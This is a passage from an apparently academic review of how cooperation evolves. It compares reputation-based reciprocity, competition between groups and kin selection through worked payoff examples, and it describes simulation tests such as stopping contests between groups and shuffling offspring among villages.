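The comparison would amount to group selection if someone used it to predict what spreads. If a village of discriminators who help only each other sits in a population of defectors, its members earn 1.2 at r_in = 0.3 and the defectors earn 0. These payoffs don't show that reputation can get cooperation started, because something had to bring enough discriminators together in one village, and the village's higher earnings matter only if it then grows, founds other villages or attracts imitators. Masuda doesn't claim otherwise, and applies the group test only to populations that already cooperate.

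The objection is stronger for the choice of norm. In the earlier example, outsiders counted every act as good, and full cooperation was stable against every lone deviant. Masuda's test rejects that arrangement only because a village of free riders would earn 4.7. If villages never displace one another, and nobody joins or copies a richer village, the extra 0.7 has no effect and the arrangement persists. The finding that full cooperation needs outsiders to use standing or judging therefore depends on better-paid groups having some way to spread, and an investigator who relies on it should say what that way is. Cooperation is stable when br_in > c without this assumption, although Masuda argues that frequent group competition could preserve cooperation even below that threshold.

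*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) models a population made up entirely of discriminators and split into two groups. Each group shares its own opinions of everybody, and people compare payoffs and move to the group with the higher payoff. If both groups follow the same norm, the larger one usually absorbs the smaller. A group that follows the judging norm can often take over from a minority position, because its members agree among themselves and give little help to outsiders who do not return it. This is group competition because a payoff difference between groups changes the population, even though nobody dies and no group conquers another. In Masuda's model, the same difference only removes an entry from a list.

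### Favouritism without a double standard

Masuda's perfect favourers treat outsiders differently by rule. He and Mitsuhiro Nakamura then asked whether favouritism could appear among people who apply one rule to everybody. Their paper, *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, gives every player an individual reputation with every group. Each group has one observer, who judges all donors by the same norm and passes the verdicts on to the group's members. Donors are discriminators who ignore group membership. Insiders differ from outsiders only in that members of one group always agree, while observers in different groups make their mistakes independently.

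Villages can disagree about a person, just as individuals do under private assessment, so a donor who refuses to help can look good to her own village and bad to the next. Under the judging norm, helping can also divide opinion, because a village that thinks badly of the recipient condemns the donor who helped him. Under the standing norm, no village thinks worse of a donor for helping, so disagreements spread much less.

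The difference is large. With 2 per cent errors and r_in = 0.3 (the paper's own symbol for this probability is θ), the formulas give these rates of help:

| Norm | Help for insiders | Help for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 98% | about 91% |
| Judging | 98% | 50% |

Under judging, other groups' opinions of a person are again no better than chance, so the gap between insiders and outsiders is about 48 percentage points whatever the value of r_in.

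Nakamura and Masuda tested discriminators against unconditional helpers and defectors. Under the judging rule with very many groups, stability requires b/c > 1/r_in, which is again br_in > c. Outsiders are equally likely to think a person good or bad whatever he does, so only insiders' opinions respond to his conduct. At r_in = 0.3, residents earn 2.6, as they do under Masuda's partial favouritism, and a lone defector earns about 2.28. At r_in = 0.1, residents earn 2.2 and the defector earns about 2.48. In Masuda's first model, strangers cannot see what an individual has done, while here they see it but disagree about what it meant. In both models, only the share r_in of encounters rewards good behaviour.

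Standing produces milder favouritism, but it is unstable when the benefit is large, as it was under private assessment. Here it is stable only if b/c is below 1/(1 − r_in). With b = 5 and r_in = 0.3, a donor who refuses someone his own village thinks bad saves 1 but risks losing 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 in help from other villages. At that benefit, standing is stable only if r_in exceeds 0.8. With many groups and r_in = 0.3, judging is therefore the only one of the two that remains stable, and it produces strong favouritism.

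The number of groups also matters if people meet at random, since r_in is then 1/M for M groups of equal size. Their condition for judging to withstand defectors becomes b/c > (M + 1)/2, so with b = 5 and c = 1 cooperation is stable with up to eight groups. Kessinger and colleagues also found that cooperation fell as the number of groups rose when they kept people in fixed groups and let strategies spread by imitation across the whole population. With b = 2, c = 1 and 2 per cent errors, cooperation under judging was over 90 per cent with one group and 71 per cent with two. It fell further with more groups, and eventually defectors could invade. Frequent interaction within groups partly offset the loss.

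If favouritism comes from separate gossip, one common record for all the villages should end it, because discriminators under standing or judging would then help nearly everyone. If it comes from a double standard, a common record should change nothing, because donors refuse outsiders whatever their reputation. Favouritism could also persist for other reasons, such as kinship, so an investigator who sees no change still has to find out how villagers judge a neighbour who refuses a stranger of good standing.

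## Testing for competition between groups

The villages in Masuda's model never grew, split or displaced one another, so a village that earned more than its neighbours gained no further advantage. In models of group competition, better-off groups spread, and costly help can spread with them even without reputations.

### Losing in each village, gaining overall

Suppose the two villages from the earlier example, one with 80 per cent helpers and one with 20 per cent, each have 100 people. Suppose also that each person's number of children equals their payoff, and that children behave like their parents.

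| Village | Helpers now | Children of helpers | Children of defectors | Helpers in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 of 100 | 80 × 3 = 240 | 20 × 4 = 80 | 75% |
| Second | 20 of 100 | 20 × 0 = 0 | 80 × 1 = 80 | 0% |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 240 | 160 | 60% |

The helpers' share falls within each village but rises from 50 to 60 per cent across the two combined, because the first village has four times as many children as the second.

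This works only if the first village's children have somewhere to live. If the land can feed only 100 people in each village, the helpers' overall share drops to 37.5 per cent.

The gain is also temporary. By the same arithmetic, the helpers' share in the first village falls from 80 to 75, 69 and 61 per cent over three generations, and to below 5 per cent after seven. The villages then hardly differ, so competition between them can no longer favour helpers. Some process has to keep making some groups more helpful than others, and random splitting can do this when groups are small. If a group of ten with five helpers splits at random into two groups of five, then about one time in five one of the halves gets at least four of the five helpers. Groups of a hundred almost never split so unevenly.

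### Groups that split when they are full

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak, in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006), built a model in which groups compete without meeting. Members of a group play the donation game with one another, and those who earn more have more children, who stay in the group. When a group reaches its maximum size, n, a random member usually dies. Occasionally the group splits in two instead, and another group, chosen at random, dies out, keeping the number of groups at g. Groups with more helpers fill up sooner and so split more often.

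If splitting is rare, one type has normally taken over a group before it splits. A lone helper's descendants therefore have to succeed in two stages. They must first spread from one member of their own group to all n, which takes n − 1 steps, and at each step helpers earn c less than defectors. Then the helper group must spread from one group to all g, which takes g − 1 steps, and at each step its members earn b − c while members of defector groups earn 0. When payoffs have only a small effect on the number of children, the effects of the steps add up. Helpers then have better than chance odds of taking over the population if

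(g − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c.

For large n and g this is approximately Traulsen and Nowak's rule, b/c > 1 + n/g.

With b = 5, c = 1 and 20 groups of 10, selection favours helping because b/c is 5 and the threshold is only 1.5. In the inequality, the advantage between groups is 19 × 4 = 76, which outweighs the disadvantage of 9 within them. With 10 groups of 50, the threshold rises to 6 and selection no longer favours helping, since the advantage between groups is 36 and the disadvantage within them is 49. Doubling the number of groups to 20 would lower the threshold to 3.5.

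"Better than chance" is a modest standard. In a population of 200, a newcomer whose type doesn't affect payoffs has a one in 200 chance of taking over. A helper with a better chance than that will still usually leave no lasting descendants, so a population that satisfies the rule may contain no helpers for long periods.

The rule depends on weak selection, rare splitting and no migration. The rate of splitting doesn't appear in it because each group is already all cooperators or all defectors by the time it splits.

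In very large groups chance matters less, and the strength of competition between groups, relative to competition within them, becomes decisive. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, analyse infinitely many groups of infinite size. In their model, helping survives if this relative strength exceeds θc/(b − c), where c is a defector's advantage in a group of helpers and b − c is the advantage of an all-helper group over an all-defector group. θ is 1 if every mixture of helpers and defectors is equally common at the start, and larger if groups made up almost entirely of helpers are scarce. With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.25 when θ = 1 and 0.5 when θ = 2. Even above the threshold, the average payoff stays below 4, the payoff in an all-helper group. At a relative strength of 1 and θ = 1, it settles at 3.

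*Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* presents group selection as a process distinct from kin selection, but *Group selection and kin selection* derives all of the first paper's results from kin selection theory.

### Migrants and neighbouring groups

Migration raises the threshold because it brings defectors into groups that had become all helpers. A defector who moves into a large group of helpers earns 5 while they earn 4, so defection tends to spread there. A helper who moves into a group of defectors earns −1 while they earn 0, so helping tends to disappear there. The more people move between splits, the more helper groups turn into defector groups before they can multiply.

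Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, calculate how similar the members of a group must be to one another. In their model each helper lowers her own chance of reproducing, by an amount proportional to c, and raises her group's chance of reproducing, by an amount proportional to b. If any group can replace any other, and selection is weak, helping spreads when

b/c > (p/q) × [(n − 1)/n] × (1 − r) / [1 + (n − 1)r],

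where p/q is the number of individual births for each group that reproduces, and r is the relatedness between members of the same group. For groups of ten, with ten individual births per group reproduction, the threshold is 4.3 at r = 0.1 and 5.9 at r = 0.05. With b/c = 5, enough migration to halve r would therefore prevent helping from spreading.

Cooperation is even harder to evolve when successful groups can replace only the groups next to them. Those neighbours are often their own offshoots, so helpful groups mostly displace other helpful groups. Akdeniz and van Veelen call this the cancellation effect. It subtracts n times the relatedness between neighbouring groups from the formula's denominator. If r is 0.1 within groups and 0.05 between neighbours, the threshold rises from 4.3 to 5.8. Field researchers often measure how much groups differ genetically to estimate how large the benefit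 of cooperation would have to be. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that this method assumes every group competes with every other, so it can make conditions look much more favourable to cooperation than they are.

Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, simulated a ring of a thousand groups, each with about a hundred people. Neighbouring groups played a game against each other in which the less cooperative group did better. When a group with a high payoff split and replaced a random neighbour, cooperation disappeared even without selection within groups. When it replaced the neighbour with the lowest payoff, some cooperation survived. Competition between groups therefore doesn't necessarily favour helpful groups, and an investigator has to check which groups win and which ones they replace.

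### Punishing defectors

Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson, in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003), asked how group competition could sustain cooperation in larger groups. The 128 groups in their model contain defectors, cooperators, and punishers, who cooperate and also punish every defector in their group. Cooperating lowers a person's payoff by 0.2. In a group of n, each punishment lowers the defector's payoff by 0.8/n and the punisher's by 0.2/n. People then tend to copy those with higher payoffs, usually within their own group and 1 per cent of the time in another. Groups then pair off, and each pair has a 1.5 per cent chance of a contest, a figure that reflects estimates of conflict in small-scale societies. The group with fewer defectors is more likely to win, and a copy of the winning group replaces the loser.

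Cooperating lowers a person's payoff by the same amount however many others cooperate, but punishing lowers it by almost nothing when there is hardly anyone to punish. In a group of 32 with 31 punishers and one defector, the defector saves 0.2 by not cooperating and loses 0.775 in punishment, while each punisher loses only 0.006 by punishing him. A cooperator who doesn't punish is therefore ahead of the punishers by only 0.006, which even rare contests between groups can offset.

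The online tutorial *Model 11* contains a reconstruction of this model, with the following results for groups of 32.

| Simulation | Average share of cooperators and punishers |
|---|---|
| Punishment and contests | 0.70 |
| Contests without punishment | 0.10 |
| Punishment without contests | 0.16 |
| Both, with 5 per cent copying from other groups | 0.42 |

Each figure comes from a single run and would vary somewhat if the run were repeated. In groups of four, the share was 0.84. In this model, cooperation requires both contests between groups and punishment within them, and it weakens with more contact between groups.

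### War

Boyd and colleagues set the rate of conflict themselves, but in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) it depends on who lives in the groups. People in the model inherit two traits. Altruists lose 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares. Parochial people are hostile to outsiders and so miss the gains from peaceful exchange. Only people with both traits, the parochial altruists, fight. Each generation has 20 groups of 26 people, and a quarter of each group migrates.

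Suppose that fighters make up 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another, and that the two groups are hostile to each other. In *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, war breaks out between them with probability 0.2, the difference between the two shares. The stronger group wins 60 per cent of such wars, and the rest are draws. In either case, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. If a group loses, half of its survivors also die, and the winners' children replace the dead.

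Over tens of thousands of generations, the simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4 per cent of people are parochial altruists. In the warlike state, about two thirds are, and three quarters of the meetings between groups are hostile. The population can switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations (about 5,000 years). In the warlike state, 3.6 per cent of people die in war each generation, less than a third of the rate that ethnographic and archaeological evidence suggests for early humans.

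Parochial altruists benefit personally from a victory, but their extra risk of death far outweighs that benefit. Almost any of them would leave more descendants by becoming tolerant or selfish, even though this would make their group more likely to lose. In the model, neither altruism nor parochialism survives without the other, because altruism helps a group win wars only if its members are willing to fight.

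### Comparing people in the same group

These models suggest a simple test, comparing the payoffs of a helper and a defector in the same group. Under pure group competition, the helper always earns less, by 1 in each of the two villages. Under a working reputation system she earns more, as in the earlier example with q = 0.6, where discriminators earn 4 and a lone defector earns 2. If helpers earn more than defectors in their own group, victory over other groups is not needed to explain why helpers persist.

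Pooling the groups can easily spoil the comparison. Across both villages, helpers earn 2.4 on average and defectors 1.6, because most helpers live in the richer village. Researchers who ignored village boundaries would conclude that helping increases earnings, and might credit reputation, although nobody in this example has one.

The test can also lead an investigator to mistake reputation for group competition when discriminators are still rare. With q = 0.6, discriminators earn more than defectors only if they make up more than one-sixth of the population. At 10 per cent, each discriminator earns 0.04 and each defector 0.20. A single comparison would then show helpers behind, even though reputation could sustain cooperation once they passed the threshold. The investigator should therefore repeat the comparison with different shares of helpers, because under pure group competition helpers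 earn less than defectors at every share.

A short period of observation causes the same error, because the helper loses something immediately and is rewarded later. Researchers should measure payoffs over enough time for a good reputation to bring benefits or, where wars occur, for the effects of victory and defeat to reach each group member.

With punishment, the opposite mistake is to rule out group competition because punishers earn more than defectors. In the group of 32, punishers earn about 0.79 and the lone defector 0.23, but punishers still earn slightly less than cooperators who don't punish. If those cooperators replace the punishers, defectors can return. The investigator therefore has to compare helpers with every other type in the group, and a small gap in favour of one of those types can matter as much as a large one.

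### Stopping the contests

The second test stops competition between groups while leaving everything within them unchanged. Cooperation should then persist if it is based on reputation and decline if it depends on group competition. When Ispolatov and colleagues switched off all events between groups, average cooperation fell rapidly from its starting value of about one half.

The simulation without contests in *Model 11* began with one group of punishers and 127 groups of defectors, so its low final figure of 0.16 shows that punishment could not spread from one group to the rest by itself. It doesn't show whether punishers would have kept cooperation going if they had started as the majority in every group. To find out, an investigator would have to establish cooperation first and then stop the contests.

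Competition between groups can also continue through copying. In the same simulation, people still copied successful members of other groups 1 per cent of the time, so a group with high payoffs could spread its customs. Forbidding all contact would prevent this, but it would also prevent migration, and migration usually harms cooperation. A better control lets people copy outsiders at random, regardless of their payoffs. Migration then continues, but a group's success no longer helps its customs spread.

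Stopping wars and extinctions likewise removes the advantage of helpful groups, but it also changes relatedness and genetic drift, because new groups founded by a few winners contain many relatives and small numbers increase drift. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) includes a setting in which groups still compete but the group with more resources is no more likely to win. Comparing that setting with one where resources decide the outcome isolates the effect of helpful groups winning, since replacement happens in both.

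An investigator also has to make sure that defectors are present and wait long enough to see whether they spread. A group made up entirely of helpers stays that way until a defector arrives by migration or mutation, even if nothing protects it. The decline in cooperation may still be slow after that if defectors are only slightly better off or if payoffs have little influence on whom people copy.

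If cooperation collapses when contests between groups stop, it may still have depended on something else as well. Efferson and colleagues simulated 40 groups of 24 people who could choose how much to give one another. When the same two people met 100 times but groups did not compete, cooperation rose at first and then broke down. Small random changes in strategy let in players who gave more than a stingy partner but less than a generous one, and less cooperative players then replaced them. When groups competed but each pair met only once, cooperation developed only if migration was low, the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest, and the richer group reliably won. With both repeated meetings and group competition, cooperation developed under a much wider range of conditions, and under many of these, removing either mechanism would end it. Someone who only stopped the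 contests would credit them with all the cooperation, just as someone who only hid the records in the earlier example would credit reputation. Both tests are necessary, and a third simulation with neither mechanism shows how much cooperation remains.

Researchers can't prevent contests between groups in real societies, but they can count them. A low count can mislead, because in Choi and Bowles's simulations a few wars can be enough to keep parochial altruists common. Groups in the simulations fight when one is clearly stronger, and wars are most frequent when between 40 and 70 per cent of people are parochial altruists. When nearly everyone is a parochial altruist, groups are evenly matched and seldom go to war, but a group that lost its parochial altruists would become an easy target.

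## Testing for kinship and assortative reproduction

Helpers can become more common even if no village ever displaces another, as long as help reaches other helpers more often than it would by chance. This usually happens because people interact with their relatives. To test for it, an investigator needs to measure how alike partners are and to remove that likeness without changing anything else.

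### Relatedness as a prediction

In Hamilton's rule, br > c, the term r says how alike they are. Hamilton (1964) took it from family trees, as the proportion of a relative's genes that are copies of one's own. Biologists now usually define it as a regression coefficient, a number for predicting one quantity from another. CSHL Press' *Hamilton's Rule*, a set of notes to an evolution textbook, gives the prediction as

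partner's expected type = population average + r × (actor's type − population average).

Count a helper as 1 and a defector as 0, so that an expected type is simply the chance of being a helper. If 10 per cent of the population help, the formula gives these results for b = 5 and c = 1:

| Partner | r | Helper's partner helps | Defector's partner helps | Helper earns | Defector earns | Helper's advantage (br − c) |
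|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 55% | 5% | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 21% | 9% | 0.06 | 0.44 | −0.38 |
| Unrelated person | 0 | 10% | 10% | −0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |

As the earlier calculation showed, selection favours helping siblings but not cousins.

Values of r can be calculated from a family tree. If one copy of a gene is drawn at random from each of two full siblings, the chance that both descend from the same copy in a parent is 1/4. If the parents are unrelated to each other, r is twice that chance, or 1/2. For first cousins the chance is 1/16, so r is 1/8. But the regression does not include ancestry, and Birch and Okasha (2015) point out that Hamilton's rule still applies if partners are genetically alike for some other reason, although kinship is the most common one. Partners must be more alike than average for r to be positive. Where 90 per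 cent of people help, a stranger is probably a helper too, but r is still 0 because the stranger is just as likely to help a defector as another helper.

The last column would be the same at any share of helpers, whereas the advantage of discriminators grows as they become more common. A constant advantage therefore suggests kinship, but this sign is reliable only if costs and benefits are additive. Queller (2011), in *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind*, notes that models in which two helpers together achieve more or less than the sum of their efforts usually depend on how common helpers are.

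Researchers have tested Hamilton's rule on robots, whose ancestry they control completely. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an arena with ten small wheeled robots, small tokens that one robot could push and large tokens that needed at least two. Delivering a small token to the right wall earned a point for the robot that pushed it, and delivering a large one earned a point for all ten. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated groups evolved to push small tokens, while related groups evolved to push the large ones together at the expense of their own scores. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) found that altruism in simulated groups of foraging robots depended on relatedness, cost and benefit, as the rule predicts.

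### When offspring settle among their own type

Assortative reproduction makes relatedness (r) positive even if no one recognises their kin, whether children stay near their parents or settle elsewhere among others of their own type.

In the two villages of a hundred people, one with 80 per cent helpers and one with 20, such sorting produces a likeness between partners of r = 0.36. This is the difference between the probability that a helper's partner is a helper, 0.68, and the probability that a defector's partner is a helper, 0.32. By Hamilton's rule, the helpers' advantage is 5 × 0.36 − 1 = 0.8, which equals the gap between the 2.4 that helpers earn on average and the 1.6 that defectors earn. In the earlier arithmetic this gain came from the first village's greater number of children, but Hamilton's rule gives the same figure without treating the villages separately.

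This is why West and colleagues treat the "new" group selection as kin selection. In its models, helping spreads when selection between groups outweighs selection within them, which depends on how much of the variation in type lies between groups. In the two villages, the variance between groups is 0.09 and the total variance is 0.25, so the share between groups is 0.36, the same as the relatedness. Raising that share therefore raises relatedness, and West and colleagues report that the two methods have agreed whenever biologists have applied both to the same problem. They prefer to calculate with relatedness because the models are easier to build and to test on real animals, and because it separates the benefits to the helper from the benefits to others who carry the same genes.

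Their conclusion depends partly on how "kin selection" is defined. West and colleagues use the term broadly, for any case in which partners share the relevant gene, whatever the reason. The narrower sense, which Hamilton preferred, covers only genetic similarity due to common ancestry, so it excludes helpers who merely seek out other helpers. An investigator need not choose between the two, because the prediction about what happens when the sorting stops is the same under either definition.

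If children settle by type in every generation, the difference between villages also lasts, whereas it wore away within several generations under competition between groups alone. Helpers keep their advantage of 0.8 until everyone is a helper, as long as r stays at 0.36 and nothing else limits the number of children.

### Relatives as competitors

Something else usually limits the number of children. When the land could feed only 100 people in each village, the helpers' overall share fell from 50 to 37.5 per cent, although r was still 0.36. The extra children in the helpful village could displace only one another.

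*Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) worked out how much this matters when offspring tend to stay near home. Its model has an infinite number of patches, each with N breeding females. A female who helps loses c offspring and provides b extra offspring in total, shared equally among all the females on her patch, including herself. Each female's many young stay on their patch with probability s and otherwise move to a distant one. The young on each patch then compete for the N places.

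Relatedness on a patch, R, settles at a level that follows from one step of reasoning. Two young born there have the same mother with probability 1/N. If they don't, they are related only as far as their mothers were, and only if neither mother had come from elsewhere, which has probability s². So

R = 1/N + [(N − 1)/N] × s²R.

With ten females to a patch and nine young in ten staying at home, R is 0.37. One female's help then has these effects:

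| Effect of the help | Offspring | Relatedness to the helper | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own lost offspring | −1 | 1 | −1.00 |
| Extra offspring born on the patch | +5 | 0.37 | +1.85 |
| Young of local mothers crowded out | −3.24 | 0.37 | −1.20 |
| Total | | | −0.35 |

The third row comes from the four extra offspring (five gained, one lost). Nine tenths of them stay and take places from others, and nine tenths of those others were born on the patch. The helper ends up worse off when this row is included, though helping seems very beneficial without it.

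Taylor put the formula for R into the sum and found that helping spreads only if b/N > c, meaning that the helper's own share of the benefit exceeds her cost. Here her share is 0.5 and the cost is 1, so helping does not spread. The probability of staying at home does not affect this condition, because more staying makes neighbours more closely related but also makes their young compete more, and the two effects cancel exactly. In the donation game, where none of the benefit returns to the donor directly, unconditional help could not spread in such a population however closely related the neighbours were. The biologist David Sloan Wilson and colleagues had already found the same result by simulating females on a grid, and Taylor wrote his paper to explain it.

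Taylor's second paper, *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*, shows that competition between relatives can cancel the benefit of helping them even when the population isn't divided into patches. The model is of a population spread evenly over a landscape, such as plants that scatter seeds around them. Helping neighbours at any distance gives a plant no advantage. Sending seeds further away doesn't change this, because it reduces both relatedness and competition between relatives. Akdeniz and van Veelen's cancellation effect is the same problem at the level of groups, which crowd out their own offshoots.

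Taylor found two main ways for helping to spread despite competition among relatives. In the first, the young help one another just before they disperse, so they help relatives but then compete mostly with strangers. If each female has k young, the condition for helping to spread is still b/N > c, but kN individuals now share the benefit. With b = 5, c = 1, four mothers to a patch and ten young each, b/N is 1.25 and helping spreads, although a helper's own share of the benefit is only 5/40, an eighth of c. In the second, the population has room to expand, so extra offspring do not have to displace anyone. Taylor doubts that this can last in any one place, because a growing patch eventually fills up and the helping type must then reach another.

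According to *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994), Hamilton's rule still holds if r is measured relative to the people the helper competes against, not the population as a whole. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* uses the formula (Q − Q̂)/(1 − Q̂), where Q is the actor's genetic similarity to the recipient and Q̂ is the actor's similarity to its competitors. If both are 0.3, the corrected relatedness is 0. If Q̂ is only 0.1, the corrected relatedness is 0.22 and br is 1.11, just enough for helping to spread.

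The formula changes again if the recipient competes somewhere else. The numerator then subtracts only the actor's similarity to the recipient's neighbours, while the denominator is still one minus the actor's similarity to its own neighbours. If the actor's similarity is 0.5 to the recipient, 0 to the strangers around the recipient and 0.6 to the relatives around itself, relatedness is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Selection could then favour a sacrifice larger than the benefit it brings.

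A genetic survey that finds a relatedness of 0.3 among villagers does not by itself show that kinship sustains their cooperation. The investigator also has to find out whether the villagers' children compete for land with one another or with outsiders.

### Why r_in is not a relatedness

In Masuda's model of villages, the condition br_in > c resembles Hamilton's rule only in form, because r_in is the chance that two partners share a village, regardless of their types.

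He derived his condition for a lone deviant in an infinitely large village. Everyone's partners, including the deviant's, are residents, both at home and abroad. Knowing a person's type therefore doesn't help predict the partner's, so r is 0, and Hamilton's rule excludes unconditional helping whatever the value of r_in. As shown earlier, r_in instead corresponds to q, the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. Alongside kin selection, Queller describes "kith selection", which includes reciprocity, where an act benefits the actor by changing what others do in return. A feedback coefficient replaces r and requires no genetic likeness. r_in fits this role in Masuda's fully cooperative villages, where helping instead of refusing raises a person's chance of receiving help on the next turn by r_in.

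Either quantity can be larger than the other. In the earlier example of a town of unrelated strangers, r_in is 0.9 and r is 0, so a rare unconditional helper earns 1 less than the defectors. In families whose members have scattered over many villages but still deal mainly with their brothers and sisters, r_in might be 0.1 while r is close to 0.5, and a rare unconditional helper earns about 1.5 more than the defectors.

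If outsiders are unrelated, r equals r_in multiplied by the relatedness of fellow villagers. With r_in at 0.3 and a village of first cousins, r is about 0.04. A lone deviant's relatedness to fellow villagers is 0, so r is 0. But if an entire village consists of a rare type found nowhere else, that relatedness is 1 and r equals r_in, which may explain why the two are easy to confuse. In a village of universal helpers among defectors, the average payoff is 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5, which is br − c with r = 0.3. A group mutant can therefore benefit from assortment, provided its members' children also stay together. Masuda's condition does not depend on this, since it already holds against deviants who arrive alone.

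### Shuffling the offspring

The direct test, introduced at the start, is to assign each newborn to a random village. Everything else should stay the same, including village size, the records and the rate at which villagers meet outsiders, so that only the link between a child's type and its neighbours' types disappears.

In the two villages, shuffling makes about half of each village helpers. A helper then earns 1.5 and a defector 2.5 in either village, so helping declines. In Masuda's villages, with r_in = 0.3 and discriminators everywhere, shuffling changes nothing, because a defector earns 3.5 wherever he is born, while the residents earn 4. Shuffling therefore ends cooperation that depends on likeness between partners, but not cooperation that depends on reputation alone.

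*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* compares two ways of pairing 100 simulated robots. In one condition, each robot worked with partners drawn at random from the population. In the other, each worked with an exact copy of itself. The robots could not remember the past, which ruled out reciprocity. Over 500 generations, helping rose to high levels between copies in all ten runs. With random partners, it fell below the level that would occur by accident, because the robots evolved to avoid helping.

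Campennì and Schino (2016), in *Symmetry-based reciprocity*, simulated a population of 50 agents in which helpers aided the nearest of several candidates. The simulation shuffled the agents' positions at random at the start of every generation, so offspring did not grow up beside their relatives. Agents who never helped always won, even when helpers started as 90% of the population and the benefit of help was 50 times its cost. Proximity alone did not protect helpers, because their neighbours were no more likely than anyone else to be helpers.

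Shuffling removes differences between villages as well as relatedness within them. Group competition needs those differences, so a collapse in cooperation after shuffling does not distinguish kinship from group competition. Telling them apart requires a separate run without the contests. If cooperation persists in that run but collapses after shuffling, sorting or kinship was sustaining it.

A second problem arises if each village has its own social norm and children inherit it. The shuffle then puts people who judge by different rules in the same village, and reputations may fail because villagers no longer agree on who has a good one. To avoid this, newborns should learn the norm of the village where they are placed but still inherit whether they help.

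Very small populations are another problem. A lone helper among ten people cannot be her own partner, so her partners are slightly less helpful than average. With random pairing, r is therefore −1/9 instead of 0, and the helper's disadvantage is 1.56 instead of 1. In a population of a thousand, the difference is negligible.

Imitation needs a different kind of shuffle, as Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, make clear. Their population has no families or villages, and people meet at random. But with probability α a person who copies someone copies the partner of the latest game. Copying succeeds with probability T. If helping and defecting are equally easy to pass on, helping spreads when

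c < b × αT/(1 − T).

Cohen and colleagues call αT/(1 − T) cultural relatedness, where α measures the link between the people someone plays with and the people he copies, and T is the probability that an attempt at copying succeeds. It works like kinship because a partner who has just received help may start helping too, so the benefit goes to a helper. If benefits are five times costs and half of all attempts at copying succeed, helping is favored when α exceeds 0.2. The model has no villages, so assigning children to villages at random would have no effect. The investigator instead has to set α to 0, which eliminates any help that depended on the link.

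Researchers cannot shuffle children in the field, but they can look at who receives help, which gives weaker evidence. Queller notes that kin selection works even if the recipient never helps anyone, as when worker bees feed a queen. Under reputation-based cooperation, people would not help someone who steadily refuses others in good standing. If people keep helping relatives who they know have a record of such refusals, that points to kinship.

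### Labels that look like reputations

One kind of cooperation survives the shuffle even though it doesn't depend on conduct. A gene, or a few genes inherited together, could give people a green beard and make them notice and help anyone else who has one. The biologist Richard Dawkins used this example, and biologists still call such genes greenbeards. Bearers find each other wherever they are born, so scattering them across the villages doesn't stop them from cooperating. If b = 5, c = 1 and a share x of a mixed population are bearers, each bearer earns 4x and everyone else earns 0, so bearers do better than the rest even when they are rare.

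Real greenbeards exist. Queller describes fire ants whose workers identify and attack queens that lack a particular gene variant. Many bacteria carry linked genes for a poison and its antidote, and release the poison under stress. Bacteria without the antidote die and leave more food for those that have it.

Donors help people who have a beard and refuse those who lack one, as they do with a good reputation, but a beard is inherited and does not depend on past behavior. If everyone in a population has the beard and helps others who have it, each earns 4. A mutant with a beard who never helps earns 5, because refusing does not remove the beard. Under a reputation system with q = 0.6, the same defector earns 2. Campennì and Schino note that greenbeards are vulnerable to such cheats.

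Other labels aren't produced by the same gene as the helping. People in one valley may share an accent and help those who have it. Campennì and Schino conclude that inherited labels of this kind generally support cooperation only if the population is so divided that people with the same label are usually kin. The accent then indicates kinship, and a shuffle would end the help. Masuda lists models that avoid this restriction, including one in which labels mutate faster than behaviour. New labels then keep appearing, and helpers who share one can benefit from each other until cheats acquire it.

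Campennì and Schino treat reputation as the case in which the label is cooperativeness itself. To test for a label other than conduct, an investigator can therefore separate the label from conduct. In a model, the investigator can assign labels at random in each generation. Campennì and Schino did this in another version of their simulation, where agents helped whoever had the most similar label, and selfish agents won again. Random reputations, by contrast, would soon become accurate, because others would judge each person's next act as a donor. In an experiment, the investigator can keep the label constant and change what the recipient is known to have done. If donors respond only to the label, they are not relying on reputation.

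Withholding all information about the recipient cannot distinguish greenbeard cooperation from reputation-based cooperation, because it hides both the beards and the records, and cooperation collapses either way. Adding the shuffle does not help, because both kinds of cooperation survive it.

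## What changes when reproduction is added to a static model

Stopping contests between villages and shuffling newborns both interfere with reproduction, so these tests work only on a population that reproduces. Masuda's static analysis includes neither births nor imitation. Researchers still use the method widely, and Wei and colleagues, for example, used it to identify 128 norms that keep cooperation stable when groups contribute to a common pool.

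Lower earnings don't make a strategy disappear unless earnings affect who has children or whom people imitate. To model this, a researcher must decide whom people copy, where those who inherit or copy a strategy live, and what limits the size of each group. None of these decisions concerns reputation, but each can introduce genetic drift, relatedness or group competition. Cooperation in the model may then result more from those decisions than from the norm under study.

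### Why Masuda left reproduction out

Masuda gives two reasons for keeping his analysis static. If the model included evolutionary dynamics, readers might confuse his mechanism with group selection. The model would also become needlessly complicated, because he would have to specify whether children stay in their parents' village or move to another, and what happens when villages grow to different sizes. He accepts that a static analysis cannot explain how cooperation starts or which outcome is more likely.

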